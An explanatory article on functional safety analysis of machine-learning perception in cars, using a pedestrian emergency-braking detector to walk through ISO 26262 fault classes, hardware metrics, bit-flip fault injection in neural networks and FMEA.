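# Functional safety analysis of machine-learning perception components

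## Perception components and the safety standards that apply to them

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. In a car, these systems include the electronics that control the brakes, steering and airbags. Engineers list the possible faults, work out how each could harm people, and add mechanisms that detect the dangerous ones in time to act. The car industry's main standard for this work is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

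Cars now also have perception components, which turn raw sensor data into a description of the objects around the car and where they are. For camera images, developers usually use machine learning, fitting a neural network to a large set of labelled images instead of writing rules by hand. Such a component can break like any other computer, but it can also give a wrong answer while every part of it works as designed. A method that starts from broken parts does not obviously cover this second kind of error.

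### A pedestrian detector that feeds the brakes

A car that brakes by itself when it is about to hit a pedestrian might work as follows. A camera behind the windscreen delivers ten images a second. A neural network, the detector, outputs a list of boxes for each image, each with a class (pedestrian, cyclist, car) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software discards the boxes whose score falls below a threshold. A tracker links the remaining boxes from one image to the next, so that a person crossing the road becomes one moving object with a position and a speed. The braking logic then calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance to that object by the speed at which the car is closing on it. The car brakes when this time is short enough.

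SMIRK is an open-source system similar to this one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a pedestrian emergency braking system for rural roads that runs only in a simulator, and presents the complete safety argument for its neural network. SMIRK's detector belongs to the YOLO family, which finds and classifies objects in a single pass over the image. The main difference from the car above is that SMIRK uses radar for tracking. The radar detects objects ahead, and the network determines whether they are pedestrians.

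The detector can be wrong in four basic ways:

- A false negative, or miss: a pedestrian is in the image, and no box for that person survives the threshold.
- A false positive, or ghost: a box marked "pedestrian" appears where there is no pedestrian.
- A misclassification: the box sits on the pedestrian, but its class is "cyclist" or "traffic sign".
- A localisation error: the class is right, but the box is in the wrong place or has the wrong size, so the tracker puts the person too far away or in the wrong lane.

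Whether a detection counts as correct depends on conventions. Testers commonly use intersection over union to decide whether a predicted box is "on" a pedestrian. This is the area shared by the predicted box and the true box, divided by the total area they cover together. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to the left scores exactly 0.5. If the testers require a higher score, the same box counts as both a false detection and a miss. Borg and colleagues list among their lessons learned that evaluating object detectors is unintuitive enough that a project team needs training in it. The results also depend on the confidence threshold, since lowering it reduces the number of missed pedestrians but increases the number of false detections.

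SMIRK's requirements set numerical limits for most of these errors. They apply to pedestrians on or near the road once the radar estimates a time to collision below four seconds. In individual images, the network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Its false positives per image may not exceed 0.1% within 80 metres, and it must place a pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position. In 99% of five-image sequences, it may miss each pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.

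### Fault, error and failure

ISO 26262 distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true or correct value. A failure is the loss of intended behaviour that results when a fault takes effect.

In the pedestrian detector, the chain might begin with a fault in which a stray particle flips one bit in the memory that holds the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The resulting error is that the network gives a pedestrian a score of 0.2 instead of 0.9. The software then discards the box, and the car fails to brake. The chain can also stop early. A flipped bit in the last digit of a weight may barely change the score, and a pedestrian missed in one image may be detected in the next, early enough for the car to brake.

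The flipped bit is a random hardware fault. Nobody can predict which car it will affect or when, but engineers can estimate how often such faults occur across a large fleet and design for that rate.

A systematic fault comes out of the design or the development process, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Suppose the tracker works out distance from the point where a pedestrian's box meets the road. On a flat road, with the camera at height *h* and a focal length of *f* pixels, a point that appears *y* pixels below the horizon lies at distance

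d = f · h / y

Suppose a developer enters a van's camera height, 1.6 metres, in the software for a saloon whose camera sits at 1.3 metres. Every distance comes out too large by a factor of 1.6/1.3, or about 1.23. The braking logic treats a pedestrian 20 metres ahead as 24.6 metres ahead, and brakes late. This happens in every saloon with that software, on every drive, so a failure rate is no use for describing it, and replacing the camera does not fix it.

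ISO 26262 relies on rigorous development to control systematic faults in software. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 software methods in the standard and sorted them by how they address faults. Good design and coding practices prevent faults, verification and testing find them, and fault tolerance keeps the remaining ones from causing failures.

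They also estimated how many of the standard's verification and testing methods would remain usable with machine learning, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Many of these methods compare software with its specification, and nobody has a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods become unusable. With a specification but a network whose inner workings people cannot interpret, about three quarters of the verification methods become unusable, while testing is barely affected. These estimates rest on the two researchers' own judgements of which methods apply and predate the 2018 edition of the standard, but they suggest that the usual defence against systematic faults is much weaker for a neural network than for ordinary code.

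In machine-learning theory, "error" has another meaning, as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from engineers in aviation, rail and the car industry. It measures how far the learned function lies from the ideal one. The gap can arise because the chosen type of model cannot express the ideal function, because the training examples are only a sample of the world, or because the training procedure settled on a poorer solution than the best available. A new network can have all three problems with nothing abnormal about it. A missed pedestrian is an error in ISO's sense too, since the output differs from the truth, but the standards and the researchers do not fully agree on whether there must also be a fault behind it.

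### From hazards to integrity levels

How much rigour a component needs depends on what its malfunction could do. To settle this, engineers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They begin with the whole car in a driving situation, for instance hard braking for no reason on a busy road, and grade the event on three scales:

| Scale | What engineers grade | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly the event could injure people | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal) |
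| Exposure | How often a car is in the situation where the harm could happen | E0 (incredibly unlikely) to E4 (high probability) |
| Controllability | How hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm | C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible) |

Exposure concerns the driving situation. It does not measure how often the component breaks.

The three grades together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which can be found by adding their digits. A sum of 10 (S3, E4 and C3) gives ASIL D, the most demanding level, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower sum gives QM, for "quality management", which means that ISO 26262 sets no safety requirements for the hazard and the manufacturer's ordinary quality processes suffice. Engineers assign a hazard's ASIL to a safety goal, such as "the car shall not brake hard unless a collision is imminent". The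 requirements they derive from that goal, including those on the detector, inherit its ASIL.

Borg and colleagues ran such an analysis for SMIRK and identified two hazards: missed pedestrians and ghost braking. They gave a missed pedestrian very high severity but also high controllability, since the driver can still brake. They gave ghost braking high severity and very low controllability, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. As an illustration, if both hazards are rated S3 for severity, since both can kill, and E4 for exposure, with controllability at C1 for a missed pedestrian and C3 for ghost braking, then the missed pedestrian is ASIL B and ghost braking is ASIL D.

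The analysis ranks failing to brake for a person two levels below braking for nothing only because it assumes the driver will brake when the system doesn't. That assumption is fairly generous for a system meant to brake when the driver has not. It does not apply to a car without a driver, where missing a pedestrian is also rated ASIL D.

### What the three standards cover

ISO published ISO 26262 in 2011 for passenger cars, and the 2018 revision extended it to almost all road vehicles. It covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The vocabulary of the first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), expressly excludes "nominal performance", how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong.

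ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers much of what that exclusion leaves out. It addresses hazards from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits of performance that can cause hazardous behaviour even when nothing is broken. Its scope includes emergency braking but excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers.

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. It applies to safety-related vehicle systems that use AI, and mainly to machine learning. It covers "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements, and so includes problems that the other two standards treat separately.

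By mid-October 2026, ISO had begun work on successors to all three but had published none. The next edition of ISO 26262 is the furthest along. ISO's catalogue entry for Part 8 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*) lists a twelve-week ballot on the draft starting 14 October 2026, and the draft's scope still excludes nominal performance. Part 1, the vocabulary, was only a working draft when ISO updated its entry in March. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the testing company UL expected a release some time in 2027. The complete edition cannot come out before then, because the ballot on Part 8 alone runs into January.

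The revision of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is at an earlier stage. ISO's entry shows a working draft under study since 3 July 2026, with the same scope as the 2022 text.

The AI document, ISO/PAS 8800, is changing more. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, and its catalogue also lists an abandoned plan to split the specification in two. On 7 October ISO registered the first two parts of a full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, one for definitions and concepts and one for general requirements. Their scope refers to "AI errors", whereas the 2024 specification lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors separately. The new standard's definition of an AI error is still undecided, and it will matter a good deal for how a missed pedestrian is classified.

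### A disconnected camera and a missed pedestrian

Suppose the camera plug behind the windscreen works loose and the images stop. The computer normally receives one every tenth of a second, and after several fail to arrive, a timer runs out. The timer needs no information about the road to detect the fault. The software then switches off emergency braking, and a warning lamp lights up on the dashboard. In ISO's 2011 vocabulary, this is a detected fault, which means that a safety mechanism detects it within a prescribed time. ISO's example is an alert on the instrument panel.

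Suppose the camera works but the detector misses a pedestrian. The detector outputs an empty list of boxes, on time and in the right format, which is also the correct output for an empty road. The tracker has nothing to follow, the braking logic does not act, and no warning lamp lights up. To catch the error, another part of the car would have to establish that a pedestrian is there, which is the detector's job.

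In SMIRK, the radar still tracks an object on a collision course regardless of the network's output. But the radar data sent to the braking module does not distinguish a person from a traffic cone, so the designers made recognition by the network a condition for braking. This is meant to prevent ghost braking, in which the car brakes without need. For the same purpose, they added a check, which Borg and colleagues call a safety cage, that rejects input unlike the training data. For missed pedestrians, the corresponding requirement is that the network identify the pedestrian.

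## Detected, latent and residual faults in ISO 26262

The loose camera plug is easy to handle because a timer detects it within a fraction of a second. ISO 26262 classifies random hardware faults like this one by whether the fault could violate a safety goal by itself and whether a safety mechanism or the driver finds it in time. Part 10 of the standard (ISO, 2018) lists six classes: single-point faults, residual faults, safe faults, and dual-point faults that are detected, perceived or latent. The class determines whether a fault counts against the hardware when engineers calculate whether the hardware is good enough for a given ASIL.

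This scheme covers only hardware faults, but a camera can deliver bad images for other reasons. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a taxonomy of faults in outward-facing sensors, treats a light detector that loses sensitivity as a random hardware failure and a firmware crash as a systematic fault. Light scattered by particles in the air, as in fog, is a performance limitation, which falls under ISO 21448. Some cases are mixed, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside. A camera that drifts out of calibration with age may fall under either ISO 26262 or ISO 21448.

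### The decision tree

Engineers classify each fault against one safety goal at a time, by asking four questions:

1. Could the fault help to violate this goal, either alone or together with another independent fault? If not, it is a safe fault.
2. Could it violate the goal by itself if the car had no safety mechanisms? If not, it is a multiple-point fault, and question 4 decides which kind.
3. Does a safety mechanism cover the element? If none does, the fault is single-point. If one does, the faults that it misses are residual. The faults that it controls become multiple-point faults, because harm now also requires a fault in the mechanism.
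4. Does a mechanism detect the multiple-point fault within a prescribed time? If so, it is detected. If the driver notices it in time instead, it is perceived. Otherwise it is latent.

A car might have the safety goal "the car shall not brake hard unless a collision is imminent". If the circuit that passes the brake request from the computer to the brakes can stick in the "brake" position, this is a single-point fault when nothing else in the car can interrupt it, because the car then brakes on an empty road, violating the goal.

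The developers now add a second processor that compares the car's measured deceleration with the deceleration that the braking logic requested, and opens a cut-off switch when the two don't match. If the circuit sticks at full braking force, this check detects it, and the fault is a detected multiple-point fault. If the circuit sticks at a moderate force within the check's tolerance, the car keeps braking, and the fault is residual.

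The cut-off switch can fail too. If its contacts weld shut, the car still drives normally because the brake circuit is working. The welded switch matters only if the brake circuit sticks later, perhaps after years, and the fault is latent until someone knows about it. A test that tries to open the switch each time the car starts makes it a detected fault. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine, 2016), a worked analysis of electric power steering by two safety consultants, relies on such a test for the relay that cuts power to the steering motor.

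A perceived fault could arise if the check also used the signal that drives the speedometer to determine whether the car is moving. If that signal drops to zero, the check treats the car as parked and never opens the switch. No mechanism reports the problem, but the driver sees the needle at zero while the car is moving.

A safe fault could be a dead pixel at the bottom of the camera image, where the picture shows only the bonnet and the software crops it out before the network runs. Many faults are safe for one goal and dangerous for another. The loose camera plug is safe for the goal of avoiding ghost braking, because without images the car detects nothing to brake for. For the goal of braking for pedestrians, it would be a single-point fault without the timer.

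Safety mechanisms are also hardware, so engineers have to classify their faults too. *ISO 26262 fault analysis in safety mechanisms*, a conference presentation, divides a mechanism's logic into an active part, whose faults may violate a safety goal, and a passive part, whose faults can do so only in combination with another fault. In an error-correcting memory, the circuit that corrects bits is active because a fault there could corrupt a correct weight, while a circuit that only raises an alarm is passive.

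The analysis usually stops at pairs of faults. However, the standard requires engineers to consider combinations of three or more when the safety concept is based on redundant safety mechanisms (*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees*, 2019).

### The time limit for detection

A safety mechanism controls a fault only if it acts before the harm. The fault tolerant time interval is the time between the occurrence of a fault and the hazardous event that results from it. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) gives the condition that a design has to satisfy:

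detection time + reaction time < fault tolerant time interval

Suppose a flipped bit in the network's weights makes the detector report a pedestrian who isn't there in every image. The tracker accepts an object once it has appeared in three images in a row, and the brakes then need 0.2 seconds to build up pressure. In the worst case, an image arrives right after the flip, so the third false detection follows 0.2 seconds later and the car brakes hard 0.4 seconds after the flip. These 0.4 seconds are the fault tolerant time interval.

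The software can find the flipped bit with a checksum, a number it calculates from all the weights and compares with a stored value. If it needs two seconds to go through the whole memory, the checksum will find the bit every time, but the car may already have braked. The fault then counts as not controlled for this safety goal, and engineers can't claim any coverage for it. If one pass takes 0.3 seconds and cutting off the brake request takes another 0.05, the mechanism is fast enough, at 0.35 seconds in total.

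The reaction must also suit the hazard. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) describes the interval as the time available to recover normal operation or reach a safe state, in which the function may be lost but nobody is in danger. Switching off emergency braking is a safe state with respect to ghost braking, but it does not protect a pedestrian who is already in front of the car. A mechanism against missed pedestrians therefore has to correct the error or compute the image again.

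Latent faults have a much longer time limit, which *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*, a set of engineering notes, calls the multiple-point fault detection interval. This is how long a latent fault can persist before something detects it. The welded cut-off switch does no harm until another fault occurs, so testing it each time the car starts can be sufficient. A weight that causes ghost braking within half a second would need to be checked several times a second.

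### "Latent" and "fail-silent"

ISO 26262 uses "latent" more narrowly than engineers often do when they apply it to any fault that nobody has noticed. *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) illustrates the difference with a model of a steering control unit in which each microcontroller has three redundant sensors. A sensor can shut down, which the system always detects, or drift, which means it seems to work while its output is wrong. The paper calls drift a latent failure mode.

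If one of the three sensors drifts, the drift does no harm by itself because the other two outvote it. It is latent in ISO 26262's sense if nothing reports it. If two sensors drift, they outvote the good one, and the paper also calls the resulting state of the microcontroller a latent error. But if the wrong value then moves the steering, the harm is immediate. ISO 26262 calls this a dual-point failure, in which two independent faults together violate a safety goal.

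If the detector's memory has no protection, a flipped bit that causes ghost braking is a single-point fault. If the memory has error correction but several bits flip at once and escape it, the fault is residual. Both faults go undetected, but neither is latent, because each does harm without a second fault. A latent fault can occur when a memory cell is permanently stuck at the wrong value and error correction repairs the result on every read without recording the repair. The network still receives correct weights, but one more flipped bit in the same memory word would be too many to correct.

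Classifying a residual fault as latent also makes the design look safer than it is, because the standard sets a looser target for latent faults than for faults that can cause harm on their own.

"Fail-silent" usually describes a unit that is guaranteed to give no output after a failure, but it causes a similar confusion because it sounds like a description of a silent error, which is roughly the opposite. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviews how researchers use the term and finds that most mean this guarantee of no output. Many of the papers achieve it by shutting the unit down or disabling its communication. The usage isn't entirely uniform, and one author cited in the review describes a fail-silent component in one place as stopping and in another as continuing in a reduced mode. ISO 26262 doesn't define the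 term.

A camera that stops sending images when it breaks is fail-silent, but a detector that misses a pedestrian is not, because it keeps sending its lists of detections on time. Fail-silence is useful only if the receiver can distinguish a broken unit from a working one that has detected nothing. The detector therefore sends a list for every image, even if the list is empty. If it sent a message only when it detected someone, the receiver could not distinguish a failed detector from an empty road.

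A unit can only fall silent after failures it detects, so calling it fail-silent is also a claim about its diagnostics. Silence can still be unsafe for the car as a whole. As Stolte and colleagues note, the rest of the system loses the unit's function unless there is redundancy, and an automated car has no driver to fall back on.

### Coverage and the three hardware metrics

Engineers measure how well a mechanism works by its diagnostic coverage. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, a glossary page, gives the standard's definition as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that the safety mechanisms detect or control. If an element has a failure rate λ and every fault in it is dangerous, a mechanism with coverage DC leaves a residual failure rate of

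λ_residual = λ · (1 − DC)

The coverage figure often starts as an estimate. The steering analysis in In Compliance Magazine uses 90%, a figure from an annex of the standard, for a plausibility check on the motor current. The conference presentation on safety mechanisms recommends starting with a conservative estimate for each part of a chip and refining it where necessary by analysing individual faults.

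Failure rates are usually given in FIT ("failures in time"), where 1 FIT is one failure in 10⁹ hours. The standard uses these rates in three metrics, two of which evaluate how well the hardware and its safety mechanisms cope with random failures. A separate analysis then evaluates whether the remaining risk is low enough (ISO, 2011, Part 5).

The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of the failure rate that does not consist of single-point or residual faults:

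SPFM = 1 − Σ(λ_single-point + λ_residual) / Σλ

The latent fault metric (LFM) leaves those faults out and gives the share of the rest that is not latent:

LFM = 1 − Σλ_latent / Σ(λ − λ_single-point − λ_residual)

Both sums cover only the safety-related hardware, which can be much less than the whole chip. In a safety guide for one of its chips, Texas Instruments (2022) lists the failure rate of the whole device separately from that of its safety-related blocks and pins.

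The third metric is the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF). It is the average probability per hour, over the car's life, that random hardware failures violate the safety goal.

| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Probabilistic metric, per hour | below 10⁻⁷ (100 FIT) | below 10⁻⁷ (100 FIT) | below 10⁻⁸ (10 FIT) |

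The chip maker Infineon lists the single-point targets on a support page that cites the 2018 edition, and the notes on Part 5 give the latent ones. The probabilistic targets appear in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) and in In Compliance Magazine, which adds that this metric is required for ASIL C and D but only recommended for B. The targets are somewhat flexible. Infineon calls its table a "possible source" for deriving a target value and mentions an alternative to the probabilistic metric, in which engineers evaluate each cause of a violation separately.

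The probabilistic target applies to the whole function, so the camera, the computer and the brake electronics must share it. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* gives the example of a control unit rated at 3 FIT. For an ASIL D goal, that would leave less than 7 FIT for everything else.

Latent faults contribute very little to this metric. Suppose the brake circuit has 100 FIT of dangerous faults and the deceleration check covers 90% of them, which leaves 10 FIT residual. Suppose also that the cut-off switch welds shut at a rate of 50 FIT and that nobody ever tests it. Over a life of 9,500 operating hours, which In Compliance Magazine gives as a typical estimate for cars, the probability of a welded switch is

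50 × 10⁻⁹ · 9,500 = 0.000475

The 90 FIT that the check would otherwise have controlled therefore contribute only about 0.04 FIT. In the steering example in the In Compliance Magazine article, 99.98% of the probability for one element likewise came from faults that the mechanism missed. A design whose mechanisms nobody tests can therefore look fine on the probabilistic metric, which is a good reason for a separate metric for latent faults. The 0.04 FIT figure assumes that the two faults are independent, which isn't always true of parts that share a power supply or a design.

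### A worked example: the neural-network accelerator

Cars often run their neural networks on an accelerator, a chip or part of a chip built for the many multiplications a network needs. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the accelerator in the pedestrian detector has a failure rate of 1,000 FIT, spread over three parts. The memory holds the weights and intermediate results, the arithmetic logic multiplies and adds them, and the control logic sets the order of the calculations. The example assumes at first that each fault could violate the safety goal by itself.

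| Part | Failure rate (FIT) | Diagnostic coverage | Residual (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 700 | 99% | 7 |
| Arithmetic logic | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| Control logic | 100 | 99% | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 28 |

The single-point fault metric is 1 − 28/1,000, or 97.2%, which meets the target for ASIL C but not ASIL D. In the earlier illustration, the accelerator would therefore meet the target for missed pedestrians in a car with a driver (ASIL B), but not for ghost braking (ASIL D).

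The arithmetic logic accounts for a fifth of the failure rate but over 70% of the residual. To reach 99%, the designers would have to cut the total residual to 10 FIT. Memory and control already contribute 8 FIT, so coverage of the arithmetic logic would have to rise from 90% to 99%. Diagnostic coverage clearly decides whether this design complies with its ASIL, and *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), a research roadmap for certifying car processors, says that this is often the case.

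Suppose 60 of the other 972 FIT are latent, for instance because the memory corrects stuck cells without reporting them. The latent fault metric is then 1 − 60/972, or 93.8%, which is enough for ASIL D.

The probabilistic metric is harder to meet. The residual rate of 28 FIT is nearly three times the ASIL D limit, even without counting the camera or the brakes. At 10 FIT, the accelerator would just meet the single-point fault metric, but it alone would use the whole probabilistic allowance.

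It helps to have both a percentage and an absolute failure rate, because the percentage can improve while the hardware gets worse. If the designers add another 1,000 FIT of safety-related memory with the same 99% coverage, the residual failure rate rises from 28 to 38 FIT, but the single-point fault metric improves from 97.2% to 98.1% (1 − 38/2,000).

According to the article in In Compliance Magazine, failure data for electronic components also vary widely, which makes the results fairly uncertain. The difference between 97.2% and the 97% limit for ASIL C is 2 FIT out of 1,000, and probably no one knows the failure rates that precisely.

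These metrics all cover random hardware faults. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that safety standards set no probabilistic targets for software, because it fails systematically. It notes that this is also true of learned components, but argues that probabilistic targets would still make sense for them.

The pedestrian detector's residual failure rate of 28 FIT means one dangerous failure in about 36 million hours of operation. This rate does not include any of the pedestrians the network misses, even though SMIRK's requirements allow the network to miss up to 7% of pedestrians in individual images.

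### Silent data corruption in neural networks

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip stores or computes a wrong value without raising an alarm. Researchers study how such errors affect a neural network through fault injection, in which they change a bit or a signal, run the network and compare the result with that of an undisturbed run.

This research began with simulations. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) reviews the research and lists Li and colleagues (2017) among those who studied how random bit flips in weights and intermediate values affect trained image networks. It also reports a finding that a single flip in one of the most significant bits of the weights can reduce a network to near-random output.

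The effect of a bit flip in a network's weight depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, one bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent and 23 hold the digits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping the lowest digit bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which is unlikely to matter. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, and nonzero values the network multiplies by that number usually become enormous.

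Many accelerators store weights as 8-bit integers with a fixed step size instead of as floating-point numbers. If the step is 0.01, a weight of 0.20 is stored as 20. Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight to 0.21, and flipping the highest changes it to −1.08. The largest possible error is much smaller than in floating point, but −1.08 also looks like an ordinary weight.

The value of a corrupted weight affects which mechanisms detect the fault. A range check compares each layer's values with the largest ones seen in testing and raises an alarm when they lie far outside that range. It should easily catch the effects of a weight of 10³⁸, but it may well miss those of a weight of −1.08, since the network could have learned that value.

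Error-correcting memory handles both cases equally well because it checks the stored bits regardless of what they represent. A widely used code adds eight check bits to each 64-bit word, which lets the memory correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. Three or more flips in the same word can go undetected or lead to a wrong correction. The code also protects a value only while it is in the memory. If a faulty multiplier computes a wrong product, the memory stores the wrong number with valid check bits. This is why the example above gives the memory higher coverage than the arithmetic logic.

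*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) studied how faults in a chip's logic affect its results. The researchers spent over three million simulator hours injecting faults into a simulation of a production-class graphics processor at the level of individual logic gates. Some faults turned results into zero, infinity or "not a number", the code for an invalid result. Others flipped bits, and single-bit flips were the minority.

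Many experiments on neural networks flip one bit at a time, which is a reasonable model of a particle striking a memory cell but, on this evidence, a rather poor model of a broken processor. Some types of corruption are also easier to catch than others. A range check can flag an infinity or an invalid number but not a zero, which is a normal value in most networks.

The effect of a fault also depends on its location. *Late Breaking Result* (2025) built an 8-bit NVDLA accelerator on a programmable chip and used it to run ResNet-18, an image classifier, which classified 75.5% of the test images correctly. It then forced the output of individual multipliers to 0, 1 or −1. The drop in accuracy depended on which multiplier was faulty, and was largest for the last multiplier in one particular unit. A single coverage figure of 90% for all arithmetic logic does not reflect these differences, and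 would be too optimistic if the faults that the mechanism misses were concentrated in the multipliers that affect accuracy most.

Faults in control logic can make an accelerator skip work or hang. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a study of an accelerator for satellites, injected 100,000 faults per scenario into a standard version and into one with redundant hardware. The faults mainly caused the accelerator to skip operations or whole processing phases, for example by corrupting a counter so that a loop ended early, and less often to hang. A timer that waits for the accelerator to finish would catch a hang but not skipped work, because an accelerator that skips work still finishes on time or even early. A simple measure reduced latent faults in both versions. The controller resets parts of the circuit between processing phases, which clears old errors before they can combine with new ones.

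All of these experiments measure a fault's effect on the chip's results or the network's accuracy. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on driving, using networks from a production driver-assistance system. Their method first searches for the weight bits whose corruption changes the car's behaviour most, for instance by causing unintended acceleration or steering. It then picks the moment in the drive when flipping those bits would be most dangerous. It found almost 30 times as many hazardous faults as the best competing method.

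The method deliberately searches for the worst cases, so the result doesn't mean that a random flip is likely to be hazardous. It does show how easily a less directed search misses hazardous flips. If one flip in 100,000 is hazardous, a random sample of 100,000 flips has about a 37% chance of containing none. Missing such flips hardly affects the hardware metrics, since one hundred-thousandth of the memory's 700 FIT is only 0.007 FIT. It matters more to designers who can't protect the whole memory and need to know which bits to protect first.

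The RISC-V roadmap calls testing every possible fault prohibitively expensive for complex car chips and proposes using machine learning to choose which faults to inject.

### When a bit flip counts as safe

A fault that can't contribute to violating the safety goal is a safe fault, and it doesn't count as residual even if no mechanism detects it. If 60% of the faults in the accelerator's arithmetic logic are safe, only 80 of the logic's 200 FIT are dangerous. If the mechanism still covers 90% of these, the logic's residual rate falls from 20 to 8 FIT and the total from 28 to 16. The single-point fault metric rises from 97.2% to 98.4%.

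The condition about coverage matters because the mechanism misses 20 FIT of arithmetic faults. If all of those are dangerous, the residual fault rate stays at 28 FIT. This can easily happen with a range check that detects large errors but misses plausible ones.

For ordinary processors, deciding which faults are safe can be fairly mechanical. *New categories of Safe Faults in a processor-based Embedded System* (2020) defines safe faults as those that can't produce any failure, for instance because of how a particular system uses the processor. It deliberately excludes how critical the effects are, since that depends on the application. *SafeGen* (2026) describes the usual approach as binary, in that a fault is unsafe if its effect can reach at least one functional output. It argues instead for grading faults by their functional impact at several levels.

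The binary rule works badly for a neural network because almost any bit flip that isn't masked changes some output slightly. Suppose a flip lowers a pedestrian's confidence score from 0.91 to 0.88. Under the binary rule, the fault is unsafe because the output has changed. But if the detection threshold is 0.5, the system still keeps the pedestrian's bounding box, and the car brakes exactly as before.

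Errors in position are harder to judge. With the camera 1.3 metres above the road and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the feet of a pedestrian 20 metres away appear 65 pixels below the horizon. If a flip moves the bottom of the box up by 5 pixels, the calculated distance becomes 1,300/60, or 21.7 metres. At 50 km/h the car would brake about 0.12 seconds late. Whether the pedestrian survives depends on the brakes, the road surface and the designers' safety margin. The error breaks SMIRK's requirement that the position be correct to within 50 centimetres, but a developer with a looser requirement could call the same flip safe.

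The duration of the fault also matters. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* distinguishes hard failures, which cause permanent damage, from soft ones, which a reset can reverse. If a particle disturbs one multiplication, the detector may miss a pedestrian in a single image, and SMIRK's requirements allow one missed image in a sequence of five. If it instead flips a bit in a stored weight, the same error can recur with every image until the weight is reloaded.

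Average accuracy is a poor substitute for this analysis. A bit flip that lowers a network's accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point could still be dangerous, because the images it affects could all show pedestrians at night. Whether a flip is dangerous also depends on the safety goal. One that lowers every pedestrian score can be safe for the goal of avoiding phantom braking, which it makes less likely, but dangerous for the goal of detecting pedestrians, because the network is more likely to miss them.

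So the share of harmless faults depends partly on what the engineers demand of the car, and the single-point fault metric is quite sensitive to that share. If the engineers could justify calling 90% of the arithmetic faults harmless instead of 60%, the total residual fault rate would fall to 10 FIT and the metric would reach 99%, the target for ASIL D, without any change to the chip.

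## What "detection" means in failure mode and effects analysis

To calculate the hardware metrics, engineers need a list of the ways each part can fail. They usually make this list with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team records how each part of a design could fail and what would follow, then decides which problems to tackle first. According to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), the US military developed the method in 1949. Ford later adapted it for cars, and the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American industry body, consolidated the car industry's version in 1993.

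FMEA teams give every problem a detection rating, based on whether engineers will find it before they release the design. ISO 26262 uses a similar term, "detected fault", for something different. A fault can get an excellent detection rating in FMEA even if the car has no means of detecting it on the road.

### The steps of an FMEA

An FMEA is a large table. For the plug that connects the camera to the computer, a team might fill in one row as follows:

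1. Function: the plug carries images from the camera to the computer.
2. Failure mode: the connection breaks.
3. Effect: the computer receives no images, and the car does not brake for a pedestrian.
4. Cause: the catch that holds the plug in place is too weak for the car's vibrations.
5. Current controls: a company design rule for catches (prevention) and a vibration test on prototypes (detection).
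6. Ratings: the team rates the severity of the effect, the occurrence of the cause and the detection controls, each from 1 to 10.
7. Action: the team specifies a stronger catch and rates the row again.

Some versions of FMEA omit the detection rating. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), which applies FMEA to vehicle cameras, ranks failures by their combined probability and severity.

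In 2019, AIAG and the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) published a joint FMEA handbook. *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2023), a white paper from the VDA's quality centre, VDA QMC, explains that suppliers to both European and North American manufacturers previously had to rate the same product with two different sets of tables. The 2019 handbook divides the work into planning, structure analysis, function analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation and documentation.

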